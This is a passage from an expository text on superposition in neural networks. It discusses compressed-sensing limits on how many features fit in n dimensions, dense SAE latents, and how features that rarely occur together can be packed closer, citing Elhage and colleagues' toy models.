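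Elhage and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the paper that popularised the exponential claim. They used compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. Recovering k non-zero entries out of N requires on the order of k ln(N/k) dimensions, which seems to allow exponentially many features if k stays fixed. But when each feature has a fixed probability of being present, k grows with N, and the number of features can grow only linearly with n, at a faster rate when features are rarer. A single network layer should do no better, because the methods of compressed sensing are more powerful.

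Real features do not all have the same p. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that several studies found dictionary directions active on more than 10%, or even more than 50%, of tokens. With a thousand such features at 10%, about 100 would be active at any time, which exceeds the rough limit for 4,096 dimensions. A network could instead give its few most common features directions orthogonal to all the others, using one dimension for each.

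### Features that rarely occur together

The calculations so far assume that features occur independently. If two features never occur together, their overlap adds no interference when both are absent. The readout only has to distinguish which of the two is present, so a network can place them much closer together than ε allows.

In the extreme case, at most one feature in a group is ever present. A readout with a threshold between 1/2 and 1 can then identify that feature even if some directions are only 60 degrees apart, and negative overlaps do no harm. The relevant limit is the one-sided A(n, 1/2), which is the kissing number. In 768 dimensions, the greedy bound guarantees at least about 3 × 10^49 directions.

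The small networks of Elhage and colleagues used this freedom. In one example with two dimensions and five features, each feature was absent 80% of the time. The network stored four of the features as two pairs of opposite vectors and dropped the fifth. This arrangement has coherence 1, so the two-sided packing bound does not apply at any useful ε. The arrangement works because the network sets negative outputs to zero. When one feature of a pair is present alone, the reading for its opposite is negative and is therefore set to zero. The two features interfere badly only when they occur together, which happens on 4% of inputs at this sparsity.

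Elhage and colleagues also found that networks often made features orthogonal if they tended to occur together. A single cap on the overlap of all pairs doesn't capture this pattern. A more realistic bound would weight each overlap by how often the two features are active at the same time, which would require knowing the joint frequencies of features in real models.
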